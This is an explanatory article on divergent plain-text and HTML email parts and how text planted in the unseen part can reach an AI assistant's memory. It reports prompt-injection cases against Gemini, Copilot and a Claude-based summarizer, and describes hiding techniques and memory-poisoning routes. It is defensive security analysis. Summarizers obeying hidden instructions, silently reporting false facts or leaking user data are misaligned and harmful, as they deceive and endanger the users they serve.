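# When an Email's Plain-Text and HTML Versions Disagree: What an AI Assistant Should Read and Remember

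## How one email carries several versions, and how an assistant comes to remember it

Most emails contain two versions of the body, one in plain text and one in HTML, the markup language of web pages. The sender's mail program writes both and sends them together. The recipient's mail program displays one of them, usually the HTML, and the other stays in the message source, where few people look.

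Sending two copies was mostly a convenience while people were the only readers. Many people now connect their inbox to an AI assistant, a program built around a large language model that answers questions about their mail, drafts replies and does small jobs. The model reads text that other software extracts from the email, and that text may come from the copy the recipient never saw. A sender can therefore make the two copies differ so that only the assistant reads certain words. Some assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next, and a sentence that gets into those notes can affect answers long after the recipient has deleted the email.

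### An email as a tree of parts

These packages use a format called MIME (Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards in numbered documents called RFCs, standardized it in the 1990s. *Media Types* (Freed and Borenstein, 1996), also known as RFC 2046, describes a message body made of parts, each labeled by content type. Common labels today are text/plain, text/html and application/pdf.

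Some parts are containers, with labels that begin with "multipart". They hold other parts, which may also be containers, so the message forms a tree. Inside a container, a line called the boundary, chosen by the sending program, separates one part from the next. A multipart/mixed container holds independent items in a set order, such as a letter and a file. A multipart/alternative container holds several versions of one thing, called alternative parts. A part can also be an attached message, labelled message/rfc822, which is an entire email with its own headers and parts. Any text before the first boundary line or after the last one belongs to no part, and mail programs ignore it. Freed and Borenstein suggested that senders use the space before the first boundary for a note to people whose software could not read MIME.

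Take an invoice that a supplier sends by email. Its source, shortened and with notes on the right, looks like this:

```
From: the supplier's accounts department
To: the recipient
Subject: Invoice for September
MIME-Version: 1.0
Content-Type: multipart/mixed; boundary="outer"        <- holds a letter and a file

--outer
Content-Type: multipart/alternative; boundary="inner"  <- holds two versions of the letter

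--inner
Content-Type: text/plain; charset=utf-8                <- the plain-text part

... the letter: 100 distinct words ...
... 30 more distinct words, stating a false fact
    about the recipient's preferred supplier ...

--inner
Content-Type: text/html; charset=utf-8                 <- the HTML part

<p> ... the letter: the same 100 distinct words ... </p>

--inner--                                              <- end of the two versions
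--outer
Content-Type: application/pdf; name="invoice.pdf"      <- the invoice as a file

... the file, encoded as text ...

--outer--                                              <- end of the message
```

The recipient's mail program shows the HTML part. Its displayed text, meaning the words a recipient can see, contains 100 distinct words, counting repeated words once. It gives an invoice number, an amount, a due date and a polite closing. The plain-text part contains the same 100 words and 30 that appear nowhere in the HTML part, 130 in total. The 30 added words make a false claim, phrased as a routine remark, about which supplier the recipient prefers. They are planted text, an instruction or false fact that a sender puts in an email for the assistant to obey or store. Either the supplier or someone who had broken into the supplier's account may have written them, and the email's source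 would look the same in both cases.

A divergence is a difference in wording between the plain-text part and the displayed text. The thirty words are also unseen-only text, meaning that they are in the message but the recipient cannot see them. A sender can get a similar result inside the HTML part with hidden text, which is styled or positioned so that the recipient cannot see it. The invoice's sender didn't need hidden text because the extra words are in a part that the mail program never opens.

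### The rule for alternative parts

In Section 5.1.4 of RFC 2046, Freed and Borenstein describe alternative parts, which are versions of the same information held in one container, and ask software to treat them as interchangeable. The sender's program orders the versions from plainest to richest, so the last is the most faithful to what the author composed. The recipient's program displays the last version it can. The plainest version comes first because, in 1996, a person with an old mail program would see the raw source, and this order let them reach the readable text first. A program may also let its user choose between versions. Freed and Borenstein called it most critical that no program should automatically show the user several versions of the same data.

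In practice, a mail program starts with the last part and works backward until it finds one it can display. It doesn't need to open the parts it doesn't display, so this procedure wouldn't detect that they contain something different. The standard has no field for a sender to certify that the versions match, and no step in which the receiving program compares them.

Freed and Borenstein expected the versions to differ a little. They noted that converting a document between formats can lose information, and they recommended giving parts with unequal content different identifiers. But they were thinking of losses that leave the plainer version with less content. In the invoice, the plainer version has more content than the richer one, and no one could tell that from an identifier the sender fills in.

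In a 2001 discussion on a standards mailing list, Pete Resnick agreed that the original definition assumed a single best version and so encouraged programmers to display the last usable part and discard the rest. The participants were concerned with equally valid versions for different human readers, not with software as a second reader, but the habit of discarding the other versions unread also matters for the invoice.

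If the software feeding an assistant can handle only plain text, it should take the plain-text part under RFC 2046, because that is the last part in a format it supports. The recipient's mail program also follows the standard when it displays the HTML part. The assistant and the recipient then read different messages, though only the sender has departed from the standard, by sending different texts under a label reserved for versions of the same text.

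DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the most relevant of email's existing security checks, does not test whether a message's versions agree. With DKIM, a sending domain attaches a cryptographic signature to its mail. The signature covers a hash, a short fingerprint computed from some or all of the message. The receiving server uses the domain's public key to verify the signature, then recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. According to *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the only thing a valid signature shows about the message's integrity is that the hashed content has not changed since it was signed. The signer's identity need not match the apparent author's address.

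A fingerprint is computed from the characters in the body, whether or not the plain-text and HTML versions agree. If the supplier's server signs the invoice, it signs the thirty extra words along with the rest, and a successful check shows that those words arrived unchanged. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a draft successor to DKIM, proposes that each domain that handles a message record that it did so, again with a hash of the message's current contents. This would help trace who handled an email, but an email whose versions disagree would still be as valid as one whose versions match.

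### Prompt injection and assistant memory

Prompt injection means making a language model follow instructions contained in material it was only meant to read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model enforces no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before. In his example, a recruiter uses a tool that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model may comply. Security people call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never touches the system and only writes something that the system will later process. David C doubts that developers will ever remove the weakness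 entirely, as they can with SQL injection, the database attack named in his title.

Email suits this kind of attack because anyone who knows an address can write to it. The invoice, however, fits the definition badly, because its thirty words contain a false claim but no instruction. A filter that looks for commands will not flag it, and a model that has learned to refuse orders in incoming mail has no order to refuse. The harm occurs when the assistant stores the false claim.

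Assistant memory is the set of notes that an assistant keeps between sessions and reads again later. A session is one conversation or one automatic run. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this memory from short-term memory, which is whatever the model has in front of it during the current session and disappears afterwards. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, for example, keeps its notes in ordinary text files in a folder, and its developers state that the model remembers only what gets saved to disk. According to its documentation, one file holds the user's stable preferences, written as directives, another holds durable facts and decisions, and a series of dated files holds each day's running notes.

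The invoice's false preference about suppliers would go in the assistant's preferences file, where entries are usually written as directives. The assistant would then have turned a remark into something close to a standing order, even though the sender gave no instruction.

A remark in an invoice could enter an assistant's long-term memory when the assistant writes a note. Dash and colleagues list four ways this happens. The assistant may carry out an explicit request to remember something. It may apply a standing policy from its system prompt, the developers' permanent instructions, which often amounts to saving whatever seems relevant or important. It may summarise a long session when the text outgrows the available space or the session ends, and save the summary. It may also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure.

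The invoice makes no request, so it can't enter memory the first way. But the policy and the summary both let the model judge what is worth keeping, and a supplier preference looks like something a helpful assistant should keep. Dash and colleagues put this pattern in its own class and give the example of a network document that presents a fraudulent login page as standard procedure. They add that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

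### From the inbox to the notes

An ingestion pipeline is the software that turns a raw email into the text given to the language model. The pipeline and the assistant's note-taking together involve six steps: fetch the message, choose a part, extract the text, give it to the model, write a memory, and read that memory in a later session. Any of these steps can make the text the model receives differ from what the recipient sees.

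An assistant connected to Gmail fetches messages through a programming interface. According to Google's *REST Resource* page for messages, the response can include the tree of parts, each with its label, headers, content and child parts; a "snippet", described only as a short part of the message text; and, on request, the entire source as one encoded string. No field records which version the recipient's mail program displayed. The recipient therefore sees one version, while the pipeline holds both and, if it requested the source, any text outside the parts as well. A developer who passes the source straight to the model gives it all of this text. If the developer relies on the snippet instead, Google chooses which words the model gets.

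Ordinary mail delivery does not necessarily stop planted text from reaching an assistant. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies planted memories in personal assistants. In July 2026 The Hacker News, a security news site, reported the first author's account of a test that the paper did not yet include. The team had connected a Gmail account to OpenClaw and sent it emails with planted text from another ordinary Gmail account. Some variants went to spam or hit a filter, but others reached the inbox and the assistant read them.

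Whether the invoice is dangerous depends on which parts of the email the software passes to the model. If it passes the plain-text part, the model gets 130 words, 30 of them planted. If it passes the HTML part, the model gets the same 100 words as the recipient. Some developers may prefer to join all the text to avoid losing any. The model then gets the invoice's 100 words twice and the 30 planted words once. Freed and Borenstein wanted to spare human users this kind of duplication.

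The next step is to extract the text. A plain-text part needs only decoding, but an HTML part mixes words with markup that sets their size, colour and position. The simplest method is to delete the markup and keep the words. Rspamd, a mail filter, has a function for this that rule writers can use, and its documentation describes the default result as content with the HTML tags stripped. But the markup also determines which words a reader can see, so a routine that only strips tags returns hidden and displayed text together, with nothing to distinguish them. If the sender had moved the thirty words into the HTML part and hidden them there, choosing the HTML part would not by itself have kept them from the model.

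The pipeline then gives the text to the model in one sequence with the system prompt, the stored notes, the earlier conversation and the user's request. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the email arrives as tool output, which is what an assistant gets back when it calls software such as a mail reader. Dash and colleagues count it as a structural weakness that a model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from once several sources share a sequence. A recipient who opened the plain-text version would see the odd remark under the supplier's name and could weigh it as the supplier's claim, but the model may well treat it as information about its user.

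By this stage the recipient may not be reading the email itself. They ask for a summary of the inbox and read that an invoice has come in, with the amount and the due date. The summary can be accurate and still leave out the thirty words that matter. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that an automated system will process the message and that the user may not read it directly.

The recipient sees even less of the process when the assistant writes a memory. Personal assistants normally keep their intermediate steps out of the chat window. Zhang and colleagues point out that framework developers treat it as a bug when those steps leak into the conversation, and that users must switch on a developer option to see them. They also assume that users seldom open the stored notes, which may sit in a folder on a server or in a database that wasn't designed for people to read. That usually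 leaves the user with only the assistant's ordinary reply, and the user can object if the assistant mentions there that it has noted a supplier preference.

Often there is no reply to mention it in. Assistants of this kind also work in the background. A scheduler starts them at set times with a task the user defined earlier, such as checking the inbox for urgent mail, and they send a notification only if some condition holds. An invoice due in thirty days is not urgent, so the scheduled run reads it, saves a note and ends without notifying the user. Background runs and conversations share the same notes, so each will read what the other stores.

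### Why a stored falsehood outlasts the email

The last step happens in another session, perhaps weeks later. The recipient asks the assistant to reorder some stock, and the assistant consults its notes and finds a preferred supplier there. Zhang and colleagues have a notation that shows what has changed between the two occasions. Leaving out a term for the assistant's configuration, the first session is

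(y, Δs) = A(s, t, x)

where A is the assistant, s its stored notes, t the task it is carrying out and x the email. The session produces a visible reply y and a change to the notes Δs. Adding the change to the old notes gives new notes, s′. The later session is

(b, Δs₂) = A(s′, q, ∅)

where q is the user's new question and b is what the assistant does about it. The email's place is empty. Everything the email contributed now sits inside s′, among notes the assistant made for good reasons.

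This is why deleting the email does not help, and neither does a spam filter that identifies the sender a day late. Dash and colleagues point out that an instruction in an ordinary prompt injection must be present every time it is to work, while a planted memory needs only one successful write. The planted memory is also harder to check. A person who looks at the invoice again can compare its two versions, but a note that the recipient prefers a certain supplier has only one version, and nothing connects it to the invoice unless the software recorded the source. Zhang and colleagues carried planted notes through this whole sequence in most of their test cases. Their later questions did not mention the email, so the assistant had only its notes to go on.

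In the second change to the notes, Δs₂, an assistant that acts on the false preference may record what it did, such as placing an order with the preferred supplier on a certain date. That entry is true, but it makes the false one look better founded, and it will remain if somebody later finds and deletes the original note.

How long the false preference stays active depends on which file it was saved in. According to OpenClaw's documentation, files of preferences and durable facts load at the start of a session, but only today's and yesterday's dated notes load automatically when the user starts afresh. A false preference in a dated file would therefore stop loading automatically within two days, though it would remain on disk. Dash and colleagues instead describe OpenClaw as retrieving memory only when the model calls a search tool. They contrast it with Hermes, another open-source assistant,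 which copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. The two accounts of OpenClaw may refer to different versions or different files. The design choice matters either way, because an assistant that loads its notes automatically will have the false preference in its context even when the user's question has nothing to do with suppliers.

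## The case for reading the plain-text part

When an email contains both versions, many developers have the assistant read the plain-text part and ignore the HTML part. They have good reasons, mostly to do with what a sender can do with HTML.

### What plain text spares the developer

In HTML, a sender can hide words by shrinking them to nothing, colouring them like the background or moving them off the screen. A plain-text part has no sizes, colours or positions, so none of this works there. In September 2025, somebody emailed a fake Booking.com invoice with a large block of text hidden from human readers in an HTML element. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, which reports findings by the security company StrongestLayer, the block included an instruction for language models to classify the email as benign. Software that read only the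 plain-text part would have missed the hidden text, unless the sender had put the same text there too.

Plain text is also shorter. Claudette, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, cuts off each email body at 8,192 characters so that one message can't crowd other content out of the model's context. Its source code, published as Docs.rs' *claudette 0.8.2*, takes the plain-text part first. A newsletter's raw HTML can contain 8,192 characters of layout code before the first sentence.

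The plain-text part is also easier to parse. A few lines of code can decode it, while extracting the displayed text from an HTML part takes something close to a browser. Adobe's *Manage the text version of an email* recommends offering a plain-text version partly because it "reduces the attack surface". That advice concerns human recipients and dangers such as malicious scripts and tracking pixels, but a pipeline that renders HTML carelessly can face some of the same dangers. If it fetches remote images, for instance, the sender learns that something has opened the message.

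There is also one way to hide text in the plain-text part. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that screens don't show but language models can read. Researchers call their use for hidden instructions ASCII smuggling. In September 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a high-volume phishing campaign that instead used them to split words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise them. This is a small problem for reading the plain-text part, because the characters occupy a fixed range of codes and a pipeline can delete them without parsing anything.

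### The tools that read it first

Much of the current software for reading Gmail from a program tries the plain-text part first. OpenClaw uses a command-line program called gogcli, whose BestBodyText function returns the plain-text part and falls back to HTML. The documentation for version 0.28.0, pkg.go.dev's *gmailcontent* (2026), also lists a function that prefers HTML and another that picks a body for display. The developer evidently expected that programs and screens might need text from different parts. The gmailcontent package is missing from the latest version of gogcli, so newer releases may behave differently.

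Gwcli, another command-line program, returns plain text by default, and its developer says on pkg.go.dev that it is designed to be easy for AI agents to use. According to OpenSkillIndex's *gmail +read*, the read command of the Google Workspace command-line tool also returns plain text unless the caller sets a flag for HTML. Debian's *mailtextbody* (2024) describes a small utility that looks for text/plain unless the user names another type.

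The code of one widely listed connector, *get_gmail_message_content* in Glama's tool directory, shows the full procedure. The connector uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools. It walks the email's tree of parts and keeps the first plain-text part and the first HTML part it finds. If the plain-text part contains anything other than blank space, the connector returns it and discards the HTML. Otherwise it returns the HTML, cut short if it is very long. A similar Glama listing, *Get Gmail Message Content*, lets the caller choose text, HTML or the raw message, with text as the default.

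Some tools are more likely to fail because of how an email is structured. The Gmail loader in LangChain, a toolkit for building programs on language models, looks through a message's top-level parts for one labelled text/plain. The supplier's invoice has a container and a PDF at the top level, and the plain-text part is inside the container, so this search would not find it.

Other interfaces leave the choice to the caller. Bird, a messaging company, returns both the text and the HTML, with either one empty if the message had no such part. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, its Gmail connector for AI assistants similarly returns two fields, plaintextBody and htmlBody. Google recommends the tool for checking the exact wording of a message but doesn't say which field to trust if the wordings differ. Developers might treat plaintextBody as the main one because its description is "Full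 body content".

The general-purpose Body property in Chilkat, a commercial mail library, returns the HTML when both versions exist. But Chilkat's *Read the plain-text and HTML bodies separately* advises developers to "choose text for an index or HTML for a viewer". That advice was harmless when people used an index only to find messages, which they then opened. An assistant, though, answers from the indexed text, and its user may never see the HTML.

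### Deleting the HTML for everybody

Some mail administrators used to take the preference for plain text further. MIMEDefang, a program for filtering and altering mail on a server, has a function called remove_redundant_html_parts. In *Question about remove_redundant_html_parts*, Goldberg (2003) told another administrator on the program's mailing list that, as he understood it, the function deletes the HTML version when a message has both HTML and plain text. He saw no good reason to keep the HTML unless one enjoyed analysing spam.

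If the server deletes the HTML part before delivery, the recipient's mail program can display only the plain-text part. The recipient who opens the supplier's invoice then sees the same 130 words the assistant reads, and may wonder why an invoice contains a remark about their favourite supplier. Planted text can still reach the assistant's memory, but the sender can no longer hide it from the recipient.

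This has drawbacks. Albers (2003), the administrator who had asked the question, replied that he had stopped altering HTML in his mail because many of his newsletters used it and he liked the pictures. A newer problem is that deleting a part normally breaks the DKIM signature, so the server has to check the signature first.

Today's connectors mostly keep the preference for plain text without the deletion, so the recipient goes on reading the HTML.

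### A whole part out of sight

The main objection to reading the plain-text part is that a sender can use all of it as hidden text when the recipient's mail program displays only the HTML. Hiding words inside HTML requires a styling trick, which a filter can look for. The plain-text part has no styling, so that filter will find nothing there.

When the Google Workspace connector processes the invoice, it finds the plain-text part inside the container, checks that it isn't blank, and returns it beneath the sender's address and the subject line. The planted words make up 23 percent of the body the model receives. If the assistant later repeats the remark about the preferred supplier, a recipient who opens the invoice to check won't find it and may well conclude that the model made it up. Instead of planting thirty words, the sender could also have made the plain-text part a completely different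 letter.

Some of these tools guard against planted text. Claudette wraps each body in tags that give the sender, subject and date, and its system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions inside them. The code also alters anything in the email that resembles a closing tag, so that a sender can't end the wrapper early. But Claudette returns Gmail's short snippet of the message outside the tags. OpenClaw marks Gmail content as external by default, and its developers call switching this off dangerous. Claudette's tags may help the model remember that a claim came from the supplier, but a rule against obeying instructions doesn't help with the invoice, because the invoice contains no instructions.

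An attacker seems to have used the plain-text part in this way. OffSeq's *New Gmail Phishing Scam Uses AI-Style Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* links to a post dated 24 August 2025, in which a researcher named Anurag analysed a phishing campaign aimed at Gmail users. Recipients saw a warning that their password was about to expire, with a link that eventually led to a fake Gmail login page. According to Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, the plain-text part contained a block of text written like a prompt, with instructions to reason at great length from many perspectives. The security blog *promptbait* (2025) also places the block in the plain-text part.

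The text was probably aimed at the AI systems that security teams use to sort suspicious emails, not at anybody's personal assistant. It looks like an attempt to tie up such a system or distract it from the phishing link. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) names delays and missed detections as possible results. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* describes what the text could do "if successful". Neither article reports that the text delayed or fooled any system, and neither mentions assistant memory. Anurag was also cautious about the motive: "I cannot say with absolute certainty that this was the attacker's intent." The text might have been filler to confuse filters, or a false flag.

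So the campaign is weak evidence about effects and better evidence about where attackers look for weaknesses. It fits a wider pattern. Sublime Security, an email-security company, reports that the prompt injections it sees most often try to persuade AI scanners that a malicious message is benign. The campaign's email passed DKIM and also SPF, which checks that the sending server has permission to send for a domain. It failed DMARC, which ties those results to the address the recipient sees, but still reached the inbox.

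Some sending services would have interfered with the attack. In a 2019 test, GMass, which makes a bulk-mail tool for Gmail, submitted an email with its own plain-text part through Gmail's API, and Gmail replaced that part with a conversion of the HTML. The supplier could not have sent the invoice's two versions that way, at least in 2019. But a sender can choose another service, and the phishing emails went out through SendGrid, a commercial one.

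### Why a scanner's reasoning does not carry over

Axway's *Double count of weighted keywords in HTML email messages* describes a problem with the company's mail filter, MailGate, which reads both versions of an email. An administrator gives each word on a list a weight of 5 and has the filter act on any email that scores 10 or more. A test email with two of the words should score 10 but scores 20, because the filter counts each word once in the plain-text part and again in the HTML part. By the same arithmetic, an email with only one listed word would score 10, and the filter would act on it by mistake.

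Axway's solution is a setting that skips the plain-text part whenever an HTML part exists. The company admits this is a potential security risk, since the two parts can differ and a specially made message could get past the policy. It calls the risk "more theoretical than practical", because the mail program will show the HTML part anyway.

That is a fair argument if the only reader is a person with an ordinary mail program, because words that nobody reads can't mislead anybody. But an assistant with the kind of connector described above reads the part that the filter skipped. In the invoice, the filter checks the 100 words in the HTML part, and the recipient reads the same 100. Although each product makes a reasonable choice for its own purpose, together they leave the assistant reading the other 30 words, which neither the filter nor the recipient has seen.

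The administrator could fix the double counting by scoring each part separately and using the higher score. The test email would then correctly score 10, and the filter would still examine both versions. A word list would still miss the invoice's routine remark, but it would catch cruder text.

### When the sender is honest

The plain-text part can also be unreliable when nobody means any harm, because many senders write the HTML part with care and treat the plain-text part as a formality.

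The plain-text part is sometimes empty. Goldberg noticed this in 2003 in spam that carried its message in the HTML. The Google Workspace connector handles this well by reading the HTML when the plain text is blank. Claudette handles it less well. If an email has no plain-text part, Claudette gives the model a placeholder for the omitted HTML body, so the assistant can tell the user it was left out. But if the plain-text part contains only a blank line, the code accepts that line as the body and reports that the message was not HTML-only. Another connector in the Glama directory returns an empty string if it finds no plain text. This adds no false content, but an assistant could mistake the result for an empty email.

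A stub is harder to detect than a blank plain-text part. In some newsletters, the plain-text part is a single sentence asking the reader to view the message in a browser, followed by a link. Because that text isn't blank, the Google Workspace connector returns it as the body and ignores the HTML. When a user asks what was in the newsletter, the assistant has only the link to work from. If it can browse, it may follow the link and summarise a web page, which the sender can change after delivery.

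Stale copies are worse because they look complete. Adobe's email software keeps the plain-text version in sync with the HTML by default, but a sender can write a custom one instead. Suppose the supplier did this in August, then reused the message in September and updated the due date only in the HTML. The recipient sees the right date. The assistant has no sign that anything is wrong, so it confidently reports the old date and may save it as a fact. An attacker who changed only that date would produce the same email.

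A developer can patch some of this with a fallback, such as reading the HTML whenever the plain-text part is blank or suspiciously short. But the sender decides whether there is a plain-text part and how long it is, and so decides which version the assistant reads. A sender who prefers to hide words in HTML can leave out the plain-text part. Gogcli would then fall back to the HTML part, and the Google Workspace connector would pass the markup to the model, hidden words included. With a fallback, the pipeline loses plain text's protection against words hidden by styling and is still open to text planted in the plain-text part. Without one, it can't read HTML-only mail at all.

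Reading the plain-text part is well justified when it is what the recipient sees. This happens when the sender wrote no HTML, the recipient uses a text-only mail program, or the server deletes the HTML before delivery. An assistant connected to an ordinary Gmail account can count on only the first of these, and only for some messages.

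## The case for reading the HTML part as the recipient sees it

Since most recipients read the HTML part, an assistant could read it too, leaving out whatever the recipient's screen doesn't show, so that it reads what its user could have read. If the assistant mentions a preferred supplier it read about in an invoice, the user can open the invoice and find the sentence. A sender who wants to tell the assistant something has to put it where the user can see it too.

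The principle refers to what the user could have read, since they may not have opened the email yet. A scheduled run might process an invoice at six in the morning, and the invoice's words count as readable if they would appear when the user opened it at nine.

Developers of spam filters came to a similar view more than twenty years ago, when spammers were padding messages with words that recipients couldn't see. In SpamAssassin's *Bug 2282* (2003), a contributor to the open-source filter proposed ignoring this padding and argued that the visible content is "the only thing that can be relied upon", since a sender can put anything in text that nobody sees. Apple's published copy of SpamAssassin's HTML code, *HTML.pm* (2004), collects visible and invisible text in separate lists. In a comment, the developers say they need to correct the rendering only where it differs from what people see in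 their mail programs, and they recommend testing with the most common ones.

### How HTML hides words, and what a filter must compute

One way to hide text is to make it too small to see. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a scam email that impersonated PayPal and contained a sentence set at one pixel with a squeezed line height. When the analysts raised the font to 20 pixels and removed the line height, the sentence appeared in the top left corner. To catch this, a filter must compute the final size of the text, which can depend on the text around it. A size of "1.2em" means 1.2 times the surrounding size, so it is slightly large inside ordinary text and zero inside text of size zero. A sender can also leave the letters at a normal size and put them in a box with no width or height that cuts off whatever doesn't fit, so the filter has to compute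 the size of the box too.

Senders can also hide text by giving it the same colour as its background. The filter has to check both colours, and the background may come from a table cell several levels up or from an image. White text alone doesn't prove that a sender is hiding something, because many legitimate emails have white words on a coloured button.

Display rules hide text more directly. They can remove an element from the page, leave an empty space in its place, or make it fully transparent. A filter can easily recognise these rules once it finds them, but they may be far from the words they affect. Cisco Talos found a phishing email that defined a zero-size style once, at the top of the document, and applied it to random characters throughout. A filter that checked only the styles written beside each word would have missed it.

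Senders can also hide text by placing it off the screen. Cisco Talos' *CSS abuse for evasion and tracking* reports a phishing email that indented its hidden text by minus 9,999 pixels, far to the left of the visible area. A filter can easily flag a number that extreme, but to catch a more careful placement it has to calculate where each line would appear, which means doing much of a browser's layout work.

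HTML comments are notes in the source that never appear on screen. A proper parser discards them, but a pipeline that passes raw markup to the model includes them. Cisco Talos saw comments used as padding mainly in HTML attachments, where they break up code that a scanner would otherwise recognise. Invisible Unicode characters can also hide text, and they work without any HTML.

### Three summarizers that read hidden or appended text

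*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products. The researcher hid an instruction in an HTML email using white text of size zero, wrapped in a tag that made it look like a message from an administrator. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email" in Gmail, Google's Gemini added a false warning to its summary, saying that the recipient's password was compromised and giving a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment. Figueroa notes that others had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that Google had already published defences, yet the technique still worked. He gives no success rate, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

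Google's response focused on recognising attacks. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it keeps updating its collection of malicious prompts, trains its models to resist them, and removes suspicious links from summaries. SC Media reported that Google said it had seen no sign of anyone using the technique. Google says on a help page that Gemini may warn the user, refuse to answer, or leave the malicious content out of its answer.

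These defences depend on something looking malicious. Removing links wouldn't have affected the phone number in Figueroa's example, though a filter could learn to flag a password warning. A remark about a preferred supplier looks like ordinary business, and Google's description gives no reason to think Gemini would exclude it. Figueroa advised AI providers to strip invisible text before it reaches the model, which works whatever the text contains. He also advised mail administrators to strip or neutralise the styles that hide text. If a server removes only the style, the hidden words appear on the recipient's screen, where the recipient can spot the trick.

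Microsoft's Copilot behaved less consistently. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, compared three places where a user can ask Copilot to summarise an email: the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. The testers appended an instruction to an email. When the email was short and the instruction blunt, Copilot flagged it and refused to summarise. With a longer, more natural email, the Outlook button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, but it complied in some mail programs. Teams was the most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

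The testers then had Copilot add a false security alert with a link. In some cases Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put their content into the link, so that a click would have sent it to the attacker. Permiso told Microsoft on 23 January, and Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days. Microsoft traced part of the problem to how certain mail programs rendered messages and handled links, and finished rolling out its fixes on 11 March. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), a vulnerability database entry for the flaw, rates its severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10.

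Permiso's tests are better evidence that Copilot obeys instructions in an email than that hiding those instructions makes a difference. The company explains that a sender could use styling to keep the recipient from noticing the appended text, but it doesn't compare hidden and visible versions. If Copilot had read only the displayed text, it would have missed hidden instructions, but it would still have read one in ordinary type at the foot of a long email.

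The third demonstration, a 2026 experiment at the security company Forcepoint, included more measurements. Gibney describes it in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. He built a small Outlook add-in that joined an email's headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a bare request to summarize. He prepared two emails that looked almost identical in Outlook. One contained extra white text at size zero, which told the summarizer to rely on a different version of the facts and not to mention doing so. The recipient saw 537 characters of this email, while the model received 1,009. The only visible trace of the hidden text was a little extra space above the sign-off.

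Gibney fixed his criteria before the test. He ran each email ten times and checked whether each summary gave the false amount, the false meeting time, the real contact's name and the real deadline. All ten summaries of the clean email had the true details and none of the false ones, while all ten summaries of the other email had the false details and none of the true ones. The false amount was more than five times the real one. No summary mentioned the hidden notice or any conflict between the two sets of facts.

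He acknowledges that the test used one message and one model, with the setting that controls randomness at zero and none of the usual safeguards. Ten identical outcomes are therefore weak evidence about how a commercial product would behave. The hidden text also contained an explicit instruction, so the test can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of hiding it. That matters for the invoice, whose thirty words contain no instruction. A Cisco Talos test gives some indication that hidden words can have an effect without one. When its analysts gave the whole HTML source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, an older small model from OpenAI, a little hidden text was enough to change the model's judgement of the email's intent from neutral to positive.

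Gibney's first recommendation is to extract the text the user actually sees and pass only that to the model. There are two main ways to do this.

### Removing hidden text by rule

A pipeline can work out from the HTML source which words a mail program would show. The steps have to come in a particular order:

1. Parse the HTML into a tree of elements, as a browser does, and discard comments and scripts.
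2. Collect the styles that apply to each element, from its own attributes and from the message's style block, and settle any conflicts between them.
3. Work inwards from the outermost element, passing sizes, colours and backgrounds on to the elements inside, until each one has final values.
4. Test each element's display rules, size, transparency and contrast, and mark those that fail.
5. Output the text of the unmarked elements, and keep the rest apart or drop it.

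The third step is easy to skip, and skipping it causes errors in both directions. Wilton (2004) opened *Bug 3139* by asking that SpamAssassin ignore invisible text. Another participant in the discussion complained that a rule against tiny fonts was catching legitimate notifications written at 1.2em, but added that 1.2em could be invisible, depending on the other styles in the message.

Rspamd, the mail filter, has code for the later steps. Stakhov (2021), in *commit 26676f3*, added a function that checks whether a display rule hides the element, then whether its font size is exactly zero. If the code has both a text colour and a background colour, the function next checks whether the text is almost transparent, with an opacity below 10 on a scale of 255. Last, it measures how far apart the two colours are:

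D = √(2Δr² + 4Δg² + 3Δb² + r̄(Δr² − Δb²)/256) / 256

Here Δr, Δg and Δb are the differences between the two colours in red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255, and r̄ is the average of the two red values. The formula gives the most weight to the difference in green. If D is below 0.1, the function marks the text as invisible. The program then passes the element's styles to the elements inside it and tests those elements too.

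For shades of grey, the formula reduces to three times the difference in brightness, divided by 256. Black text on white scores about 2.99. On a white background with brightness 255, grey text at brightness 247 scores 0.094, so the function treats it as hidden. Text at 246 scores 0.105 and counts as visible, although most people would struggle to read either. One-pixel text also counts as visible because its size isn't zero. This version of the function doesn't check whether text is off the screen or cut off by its box.

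Rspamd's code has changed since 2021. The first committed version of its `is_visible` helper returned true for elements the program had marked invisible, which suggests how easily visibility rules go wrong. Rspamd's *commit 909a594* saves invisible content to a separate buffer, so the program can examine it without mixing it into the displayed text.

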